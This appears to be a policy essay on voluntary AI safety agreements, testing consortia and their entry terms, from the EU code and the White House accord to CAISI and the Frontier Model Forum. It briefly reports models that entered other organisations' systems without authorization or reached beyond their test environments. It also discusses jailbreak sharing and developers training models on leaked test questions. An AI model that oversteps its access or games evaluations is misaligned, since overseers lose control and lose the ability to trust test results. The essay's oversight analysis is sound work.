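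Signing the code is voluntary, but complying with the EU's AI Act, the law behind it, is mandatory. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and apply to every company that offers one in the EU, including Meta, which refused to sign. Following the code is one way for a company to show that it complies. A company therefore can't escape the duties by staying out of the code, unlike an outsider in Barrett's model of treaties that nobody can enforce.

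The European Commission gave signatories a year to adjust. During that year, its AI Office would treat a signatory that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and would work with it instead of accusing it of breaking its commitments. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The leniency ended on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, test models itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are four months old, so it is too early to judge how firmly the Commission will use them.

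The maximum fine deters some developers much more than others. A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a fine of up to €600 million. If skimping on tests would save it €50 million, a chance of just over 8 percent of receiving the maximum fine would deter it. A start-up with billions from investors but hardly any sales faces at most €15 million. If skimping would save it €20 million, even the certainty of that fine would not deter it. The Commission could still order it to withdraw its model, but a company with few European customers would lose little.

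The code also lets small firms comply in simpler ways, and they can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. The EU normally counts a firm as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. An independent start-up with 100 employees, a billion euros in the bank and no sales would qualify, however powerful its model. The simpler terms make sense for developers that lack the means to comply, but staff numbers and sales are a poor measure of an AI developer's means.

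Developers of the most powerful models generally have to bring in outside evaluators. They can skip this step if the model is as safe as one that has already been evaluated this way, or if they searched early enough and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but a developer that doesn't want to be tested has little reason to search hard.

Signatories can expect fewer requests for information than other companies, and the Commission can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. If officials look less closely at signatories, as they did at participants in the American 33/50 programme, a careless developer has a good reason to sign.

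### The White House accord gets its deadlines

The six companies that signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026, did not have to show that they had its four layers of control in place. The first layer is supposed to stop models from hacking other systems or entering them in unintended ways. According to Infosecurity Magazine, three of the signatories had already disclosed such incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had reported models that reached beyond their test environments.

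The accord is two pages long, and its signatories accepted that turning its measures into law might eventually make sense. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. According to Gold and Talcott (2026) in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short, but it was unclear what they would be.

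The dates came two months later. On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories, and CNA (2026) quotes the White House statement on what they agreed:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor. It will also announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet by the same date to review its compliance.

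(The statement lists SpaceX as a signatory, where reports from September list xAI. Elon Musk signed for the company.)

The dates help show how much the accord required of its members. If every signatory had already operated all four layers, as AI Central claimed, none would have needed a deadline for hiring an auditor. Some may have already had an auditor and agreed to the date for the sake of the others, but the claim looks doubtful for at least some signatories.

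The deadlines are in an odd order, because the auditors may arrive a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The word "internal" also suggests that each company could write its own standards. An auditor would then check whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a company that set low standards could pass easily.

The companies also choose their auditors. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees this as a strength of the accord because it avoids the problems of government licensing. But an auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, and the accord does not require anyone to publish the audit results.

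Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The deadlines make failure easier to identify if outsiders learn whether each company met them. The White House could publish the name of each auditor and the date of each board meeting without revealing anything sensitive.

It isn't clear who would follow up after January. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. If the 120 days began that day, they end in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the last deadline.

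### Could the Federal Trade Commission punish a broken promise?

The accord sets no penalty, but the Cato Institute argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against companies that fail to keep their commitments, because they made them in public. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has done so against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

It would have to show that a company made a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable customers and mattered to their decisions. A promise to hire an auditor by December 31 is specific enough to test, but a promise to "aim to" hold a board meeting is much harder to use because the company can say it did intend to hold one. Customers also may not care about these promises. A bank choosing a model for its own systems might read the accord, but most people who use a free chatbot have probably never heard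 of it.

Even a successful FTC case would usually end with an order to stop the deception. The company would face fines mainly if it broke that order, so a signatory's first violation would generally bring no fine. The President didn't seem to have the FTC in mind either. Duball reports that when the President was asked about misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with it, but not the FTC.

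Cato worries that the government has too much freedom. Nobody has specified what makes a company's controls good enough, whether a positive audit protects it from legal action, or which sanctions the government could use. Undefined sanctions are open to abuse and are a poor deterrent. Suppose a company that skimps on controls has a 50 percent chance of being punished, but one that complies still has a 30 percent chance because officials dislike it for other reasons. Complying then lowers the risk by only 20 percentage points, so the company has much less reason to comply than if punishment depended only on its conduct.

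This kind of enforcement would make joining riskier than staying out, because a developer that never signed has no promise to break. That risk could keep out developers that don't intend to comply, as in the model by Han and his colleagues. But it also gives careful companies a reason to ask for vaguer wording, and the phrase "will aim to" may already be an example.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

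Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body with a broader role than the accord's. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed it in July 2026, and OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on the idea with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

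Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays a report that the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry first. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies then decided to go ahead without government oversight.

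Its planned work covers several gaps in the accord. According to 李, it would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and spell out how companies should carry out the promises they have made. It would also accredit auditors, which could stop a company from choosing the most lenient one. The working group has not decided whether the body should test models itself or how it would share that work with CAISI, the government's testing centre.

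Membership is also undecided. Meta and many developers of open models are expected to fall outside the first round of evaluations, but the standards could apply to them later if their models reach a capability level that the Authority would set.

How the Authority sets its threshold could matter more than any other admission rule. If it fixed the threshold at the capabilities of the best closed models on the day it opened, open models might cross it within about half a year, judging by how closely Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed closed models on cyber tasks. If it instead raised the threshold whenever the best models improved, developers of open models could stay outside the agreement permanently, even after their models had become dangerous.

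Reports disagree on how far the plan has got. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies were already approaching Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, to lead it, whereas 李 reports that some candidates on the list had not yet been contacted. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the founders hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. There was no news of a launch by early December.

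Stan adds that the body's enforcement powers are still unknown, and the comparison with FINRA is weakest here. American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that it expels generally can't stay in business. FINRA also answers to a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which hears appeals from firms that FINRA punishes or refuses to admit. Without a similar law requiring membership, an AI developer expelled from the Authority could keep selling its models.

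Hassabis wants the industry to provide most of the money so that the body can hire good people and pay for large-scale tests. That would ease the shortage of testers, but it would also make the body reluctant to lose a large member, which Barrett described as the problem with threatening expulsion.

### The Paris Call and the growing pile of pledges

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron announced on November 9, 2026, is the easiest of these agreements to join. Six countries and ten companies signed, and it remains open to others. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

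BetaKit reports that the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems, and shut down systems that go wrong. They also agreed to disclose their models' capabilities and risks and to follow common technical standards. BetaKit adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce these commitments.

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. The missing limits are probably the bigger flaw. If companies promise to shut down a system when something goes wrong but don't agree on what counts as going wrong, nobody can say whether a company has broken its promise, so a penalty wouldn't help.

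A company's record has little effect on whether it can sign. Mistral signed even though, five months earlier, it still had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. That record might have been a good reason to admit it on stricter terms, with a deadline for the overdue framework, but an agreement that anyone can endorse has no way to set such terms.

Some of the other signatories are a poor fit. Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, and Hugging Face is best known for hosting models that other people built. Some signatories of the 2023 White House commitments were an equally poor fit.

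Companies can now choose among many pledges. In December, LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reported on the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles that the Ditchley Foundation drafted after King Charles invited developers to a meeting in Scotland. OpenAI and Anthropic signed them, and each has joined six agreements since July 2023, three of them in about ten weeks. The other five are the White House and Seoul commitments, the EU code, the accord and the Paris Call.

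The threat of expulsion is weaker if a developer can sign a new pledge a few weeks later and get new publicity, because it then loses much less by being expelled. A simple remedy would be to ask applicants to each new agreement which earlier promises they have not kept.

### The terms side by side

| Agreement | Who may join | What it must show at entry | What is due later | Who checks | What follows a failure |
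|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Firms able to develop or deploy frontier models | Published risk guidelines, safety reviews, support for research | Participation and at least three years of funding | The Forum, at entry | No published rule |
| Seoul commitments | Companies that agree to the text | Nothing | Safety framework by February 2025 | Outside groups such as METR | Public criticism |
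| EU code of practice | Any provider of a general-purpose model | Nothing | Depends on the chapters signed; for the most powerful models, a framework, model reports and usually outside evaluation | The EU's AI Office | Under the AI Act, fines or withdrawal of the model |
| White House accord | Six signatories so far, with no clear route for others | Nothing | Internal team and auditor by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 | Auditors that the companies choose | No set penalty; possible FTC action |
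| Standards Authority (planned) | Undecided | Undecided | Incident reports and outside tests | Accredited auditors, perhaps also the Authority | Unknown |
| Paris Call | Any new endorser | Nothing | Independent tests, warnings and shutdowns, with no known dates | Unclear | Unclear |

No agreement covers all the leading developers. Fourteen companies signed the White House accord or the Paris Call, but only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both, and no Chinese developer signed either.

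### Do strict entry rules protect the largest companies?

Critics of strict entry rules suspect that safety is partly an excuse for them. In September 2026, the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel". The Straits Times reports that he accepted that AI needs guardrails but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect.

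Cohere has its own interest in objecting, because its safety framework is the least complete of the twelve that METR compared and a demanding standard would probably burden it more than most. That doesn't make the objection wrong, and the Cato Institute makes a similar point about the accord, which gives smaller developers no say in rules that may eventually govern them. 李 reports the same worry about the Standards Authority, especially for developers of open models.

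Strict rules can favour large companies even when nobody intends it. If an outside audit costs $5 million, that is 0.025 percent of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 10 percent for one that takes in $50 million. The small company may be unable to afford the audit even if its models are safer.

Excluding a competitor is also a legal risk. In 1945, the US Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers, over bylaws that made it much harder for competitors of existing members to join. In 1961, the court let a maker of gas burners sue an industry association that had refused its burner a seal of approval. The maker claimed that the tests were not objective, that its competitors had influenced them, and that gas companies would not supply gas for burners without the seal.

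Those cases suggest that a body takes the greatest legal risk when companies need its approval to do business and their competitors decide who gets it. A developer can do business without joining the Frontier Model Forum or the accord, but it might need the Standards Authority's approval if large customers began to insist on it. Admitting every developer would not remove the legal risk, because competitors that agree to delay their releases may be breaking antitrust law however many take part.

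Defenders of strict entry reply that a promise means little if anyone can make it without proof. The record so far mostly supports them. Many Seoul signatories missed their deadline, and the accord's members needed another two months just to agree on dates. Their argument is weaker for the EU code, which is open to any provider but has serious penalties, because open entry makes a promise empty only when nobody checks it afterwards.

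The two sides are also partly arguing about different things. Cohere wants a say in writing the rules, which it could have without anyone certifying its models as safe. But if every entrant had a vote, they could loosen the standard, as in the voting model described earlier. FINRA deals with this by reserving some board seats for small firms while giving more seats to people from outside the industry than to people in it. An AI body could do the same. It could also publish its entry criteria and let someone other than a competitor decide on applications and hear appeals, which should make an antitrust case against it harder to win.

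### Which agreements can deal with free-riding

A developer can free-ride on a safety agreement by staying out while others do the work, or by joining and not complying. Only the EU code has an effective way to deal with both. EU law binds developers that refuse to sign, and the AI Office can investigate those that sign and do nothing. The office also doesn't compete with the companies, so it has less reason than another member would to excuse an important developer. But it can do little to a developer with no assets or customers in Europe.

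The accord does much less. It has dates and outside auditors but no power over a company that stays out. Cato makes this point with the example of a new developer that appears tomorrow and ignores the standard. Courts might eventually treat the accord's controls as normal good practice and hold such a company to them, but that could take years. Companies that did sign risk a penalty only from the FTC, and that penalty is uncertain.

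The Forum's main safeguard is its control over admission. It can keep out a developer that has published nothing, and outsiders don't receive the information that members share. Its published criteria don't cover a member that meets them when it joins and later stops meeting them. None of these agreements has a published rule for expelling a member. That matters least for the EU code, because a company that left would still have to obey the law.

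The Standards Authority could become the strongest of the voluntary bodies if it accredits auditors and makes members report incidents. But Meta's absence would be a problem even if its models were less capable than the founders' best. ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. A voluntary body can't make Meta join, and members that compete with Meta could use its absence to justify loosening their own standards.

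The Paris Call has no known way to deal with either kind of free-riding. If Z.ai still had no safety framework, the Forum's criteria would require it to turn the company away, but Z.ai could still endorse the Paris Call. It could also sign the EU code, though there an office would have the power to request the missing framework.

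## Admission to AI evaluation consortia

Evaluators don't need Z.ai to publish a safety framework before they test its models. CAISI and AISI have both tested GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. A test can be useful whatever the developer intends, unlike a promise, which has little value if the developer won't keep it.

Testing careless developers' models may even be the best use of a tester's time. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of careless developers' models have a dangerous flaw, compared with 2 percent of careful developers' models, and that a test finds 80 percent of these flaws and never raises a false alarm. A hundred tests would find 16 flaws on average in the careless developers' models and fewer than two in the careful developers' models. A consortium that admits only careful developers therefore does most of its testing on the models least likely to have dangerous flaws.

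But a tested model can still be unsafe. If the test finds nothing wrong with a careless developer's model, the model still has a 4.8 percent chance of having a flaw, more than twice the risk of an untested model from a careful developer. Customers who take "tested" to mean "passed" would choose the riskier model.

An entrant can also leak the members' tests and findings, or use them while offering nothing in return. How much this matters depends on what members share.

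### An open consortium of more than 280 organisations

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that includes CAISI, announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2023. It brought together more than 280 organisations to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI. In May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and widened its purpose to include promoting American AI.

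According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, any organisation that can contribute expertise, products, data or models may apply to join, even from outside the United States. NIST screens applicants and accepts suitable ones on a first-come, first-served basis. MeriTalk reports that NIST will probably review applications twice a year. None of NIST's listed entry terms concerns a developer's safety practices.

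Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint work with a federal laboratory. The contract must name every person who takes part, even informally.

Open entry suits most of the consortium's work. Its six task groups will draft standards, compare ways of evaluating AI and write templates for documenting models. A careless developer could help write a template without learning much that it could misuse. The group on chemical and biological security may need to be more cautious about admitting developers, depending on how much detail its members share.

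A body this large would struggle to keep test questions secret. If each of 280 members had only a 0.5 percent chance of leaking them in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 75 percent.

### Testing agreements with the US government

CAISI tests unreleased models under separate agreements with individual developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in 2024. On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have renegotiated theirs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The article counts these five as all the major American developers, which leaves out Meta.

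NIST's announcement mentions no safety standard that a developer must meet before signing. Developers often give CAISI models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models are capable of. This testing works just as well for a developer with poor safeguards, but it measures only how dangerous a model could be and not how well the developer protects the public from it.

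By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's announcement didn't list the models or their results, so outsiders could see that xAI had agreed to testing but not how its models did. That summer, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade and moved it from fourth place to seventh. The grade shows that a developer can have a testing agreement and still do badly on safety, though it isn't evidence that CAISI's testing failed, because the institute grades companies' practices and CAISI tests models.

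CAISI can also test models from some developers that have signed no agreement. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models. For a developer that releases its weights, the main benefit of an agreement is that testing can start before the release, while the developer can still fix or withhold the model. CAISI has no announced power to require either, and NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary.

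In June 2026, President Trump ordered another voluntary scheme, a framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Officials completed it by the deadline in early August, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Wang (2026) reports in the DigiTimes article *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials did not disclose the document, how they would measure the models or when companies would start using it. A company could therefore take part without customers knowing how its model had been tested.

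### Findings that only members receive

The Frontier Model Forum shares more sensitive material with far fewer companies. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported in March 2025 that every member had signed the agreement. Members share information about flaws, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The Forum restricted the sharing to members, so a newcomer first had to pass its entry test.

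An entrant that reads the others' jailbreaks and reports none of its own does little direct harm. The members lose nothing when one more company fixes its model, and the public gains. The greater danger is a leak, because anyone who obtains a jailbreak that companies haven't yet blocked can use it. If six members each have a 2 percent chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 11 percent. Adding an entrant with weak security and a 10 percent chance of leaking would raise that to about 20 percent.

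Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members shared collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols in the programme's first year, and that this helped them make their models safer. However, the Forum was judging its own programme and gave no figures. It could publish how many reports each member contributed without revealing their contents.

A member may share little information because its lawyers worry about antitrust law or lawsuits, rather than because it is free-riding. In that case, better legal protection would do more than threatening to expel it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share.

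The Forum also planned to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. This would be a form of early admission, because a company could receive warnings without passing the Forum's entry test. The Forum did not say what such a company would have to show or provide before receiving information.

Commercial rivalry could limit what members share in the pilot. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that copy American models by collecting their outputs. Members have a reason not to share detection methods with a developer they suspect of copying. They could still warn it about a jailbreak that affects its own models, which requires much less trust.

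### Belonging without contributing

The White House audit by Wang and colleagues shows how little joining a body may involve. All 16 companies earned credit for joining a forum for sharing information, because all of them belonged to NIST's consortium. Far fewer earned credit for the other three practices under the same commitment:

| Practice | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Joined a forum for sharing information | 16 |
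| Shared information with other companies | 9 |
| Belonged to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shared information with government | 2 |

Wang and colleagues didn't count the consortium as a forum for sharing information on risks, because it wasn't clear that its members shared such information there. Most of the seven developers that qualified did so through the Frontier Model Forum. There was no public evidence that the other nine belonged to such a forum.

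This suggests a company can collect memberships without contributing much, but it doesn't prove that the nine were free-riding. They may have shared information privately, or the consortium may have offered them no suitable place to share it, since its main purpose was to develop standards.

Even the seven may have received too much credit. The audit stopped at the end of 2024, three months before the Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement. Until then the Forum had mainly been working out the terms, though it also held some early briefings. For example, it helped notify researchers at other firms about jailbreaks Anthropic was publishing. An auditor could learn more by counting what each company contributed, such as flaws reported, tests shared or models handed over.

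Only OpenAI and Anthropic had credit for sharing information with government, which they earned through their 2024 testing agreements. Google and Microsoft would presumably earn it now under the same rule, bringing the total to four. xAI wouldn't change the count because it never signed the White House commitments.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Developers can also test one another's models without a consortium. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of its own safety tests on the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's findings, and OpenAI (2025) published its own on the same day in August.

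The terms were modest. Each company tested publicly available models through the ordinary developer interface. Each relaxed some of the outside filters that would have interfered with the tests. They exchanged results before publishing to avoid major misunderstandings.

Access wasn't quite equal. Anthropic couldn't run tests that needed the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, while OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning and quoted long passages of it.

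Both companies published unflattering results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with simulated users who wanted help with bombs or terrorist attacks, but it rated OpenAI's o3 at least as well behaved as its own models. OpenAI found that Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and that they refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions on tests of whether models make up facts. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that the tests found no serious misalignment but raised clear concerns.

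Rivals can test each other and publish the results without obviously using them as advertising, as two companies have done. But either company could have answered an unfair report with one of its own, and a small developer would have less power to do that. They also had the two best safety frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, so their exchange is weak evidence about how a careless partner would behave.

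There is also little evidence that the exchange made either company safer. Anthropic wrote that it had learned about limitations in its models and improved its own tools. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched what it was already working on. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which the tests didn't cover. Neither company appears to have announced a second round.

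Much of this arrangement could extend to a developer with weaker safeguards. Members could test its public models without giving it anything, and could test those with downloadable weights on their own computers. The developer would learn about flaws it might never have found alone.

Letting the entrant test the members' models in return is the difficult part. It would need access with some filters relaxed, and its staff might misuse that access or fail to protect it. It could also save the answers to help train a competing model. Even OpenAI and Anthropic had trouble separating safety testing from competitive use. In August 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking terms that forbid customers from building competing products. Anthropic promised to keep access open for safety tests.

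An exchange with a weaker developer could therefore be one-way at first. Members would test the entrant's model and share the results with the entrant, which could test their models once it had shown it could protect what it learned. Members would lose little by waiting, because a developer that has done little safety work probably has few useful tests to offer.

The entrant may also fear publication more than OpenAI or Anthropic did. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. The same delay would give an entrant time to improve without letting it keep a bad result secret permanently.

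### Test questions that developers haven't seen

A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every question that testers send to the model. Unless the contract forbids it, the developer can save those questions and train its next model to answer them well. Publishing the questions can have the same effect. OpenAI's report prints several of its test prompts, including a password that a model was supposed to keep secret, so a later model may have seen them in training.

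Leaks can make a test almost worthless. In the example at the beginning of this section, the test found 80 percent of dangerous flaws. If a careless developer had trained on the questions and the test found only 20 percent of those flaws, a clean result would leave a 17 percent chance of a flaw, compared with 20 percent without any test.

Evaluators usually keep some test questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, a platform launched in July 2026, will grade models on "exclusive data", according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). For its comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used nine public benchmarks and an internal one, PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite software tools in another programming language. If a model does much better on public questions than on equally difficult secret ones,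 its developer may have trained it on the public ones.

The secret set needs to be reasonably large. Suppose a developer has trained its model to behave well on every public question, but the model still behaves dangerously in 20 percent of new situations. With ten secret questions, the model has an 11 percent chance of behaving well on all of them. With 50, the chance is about 1 in 70,000, as long as the questions are different enough from one another.

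CAISI can run an open model on its own computers, so the developer never sees the test questions. With a closed model, CAISI depends more on the developer's cooperation. CAISI's 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, which should help.

A drawback of secret questions is that outsiders can't judge whether the test was any good. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the group of government experts that CAISI brings together for national security testing has not disclosed which benchmarks it will use. A tester could publish the subjects it covered, the number of questions and a few retired examples while keeping the rest secret.

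### What members may say in public

NIST has a strict rule to stop consortium members from presenting membership as approval. The amended contract gives them one approved paragraph for describing the consortium, which states that NIST doesn't evaluate commercial products there and "does not endorse any product or service used". Members may repost NIST's own announcements but must clear outside articles with NIST first.

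This rule is much stricter than the practice at the consortium's launch, when NIST published statements from "current and provisional members". In one, Adobe wrote that it was honoured to join and that AI systems must earn trust. A member bound by the new contract couldn't publish such a statement on its own. NIST promises "appropriate action" against members that break the rule but does not say what that would be.

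The CAISI announcement mentions no similar rule, although the agreements may contain one. A rule would be more useful there, because CAISI does test products. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that when Microsoft signed, its chief responsible AI officer called rigorous testing "essential to building trust and confidence in advanced AI systems". Testing should build trust only if the results are good, and customers may never see them.

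Letting developers choose which results to publish wouldn't solve this. Suppose a careless developer's model takes ten tests and has a 30 percent chance of looking good on each. If the tests are independent, the developer has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one good result to advertise. A better rule would require a developer that mentions testing to name the tester, the version of the model and every kind of test, and to summarise the bad results as well as the good. Testers could keep the dangerous details private.

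### Giving access in stages

A consortium can admit a developer early without showing it everything. Cybersecurity specialists already label sensitive information by how far the recipient may pass it on, from named individuals only to the general public. The Forum has proposed reporting tiers for tests of biological risks, according to its *Publications* page. An AI consortium could set similar stages for entrants, most of which resemble something that already exists:

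| What the entrant has done | What it could receive | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Joined shared research | Draft standards and testing methods | NIST's consortium |
| Handed over a model | Its own results and advice on fixing problems | CAISI's agreements |
| Fixed problems and protected confidential material | Warnings about flaws that affect its models | The Forum's planned pilot with non-members |
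| Met the full standard | Other members' findings and a chance to test their models | The Forum's agreement, and the OpenAI and Anthropic exchange |

These arrangements belong to different bodies, so a developer that does well in one doesn't automatically move on to the next. A single body could connect them by stating in advance what a developer must do to reach each stage.

In the second stage, a developer gives a tester access to its model in exchange for the results. In 2024, NIST announced that its AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on possible safety improvements. A developer can't free-ride, because it gets results only by providing a model to test. The tester bears most of the cost and may have to choose which applicants to test first. It should usually test capable models from careless developers before less capable models.

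An independent organisation, rather than a competitor, should do the testing at this stage, because it has no rival model to improve and entrants may show it problems they would hide from other members. OpenAI made a related point after the 2025 exchange, writing that CAISI, AISI and similar organisations are particularly valuable for standardising tests.

Government testers have weaknesses of their own. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that CAISI still had no permanent legal standing, and that an earlier director had been forced out after four days because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. The Pentagon was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic while CAISI was testing the company's models. A developer might reasonably hesitate to give sensitive findings to a government that is fighting it in court, and a Chinese developer would have even more reason to.

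Using more than one tester would reduce this problem. Microsoft signed similar agreements with CAISI and AISI at the same time, so it would still have an outside tester if either lost its funding or independence. Z.ai might accept a tester in a third country, provided the tester sent its results to the consortium as well as to Z.ai.
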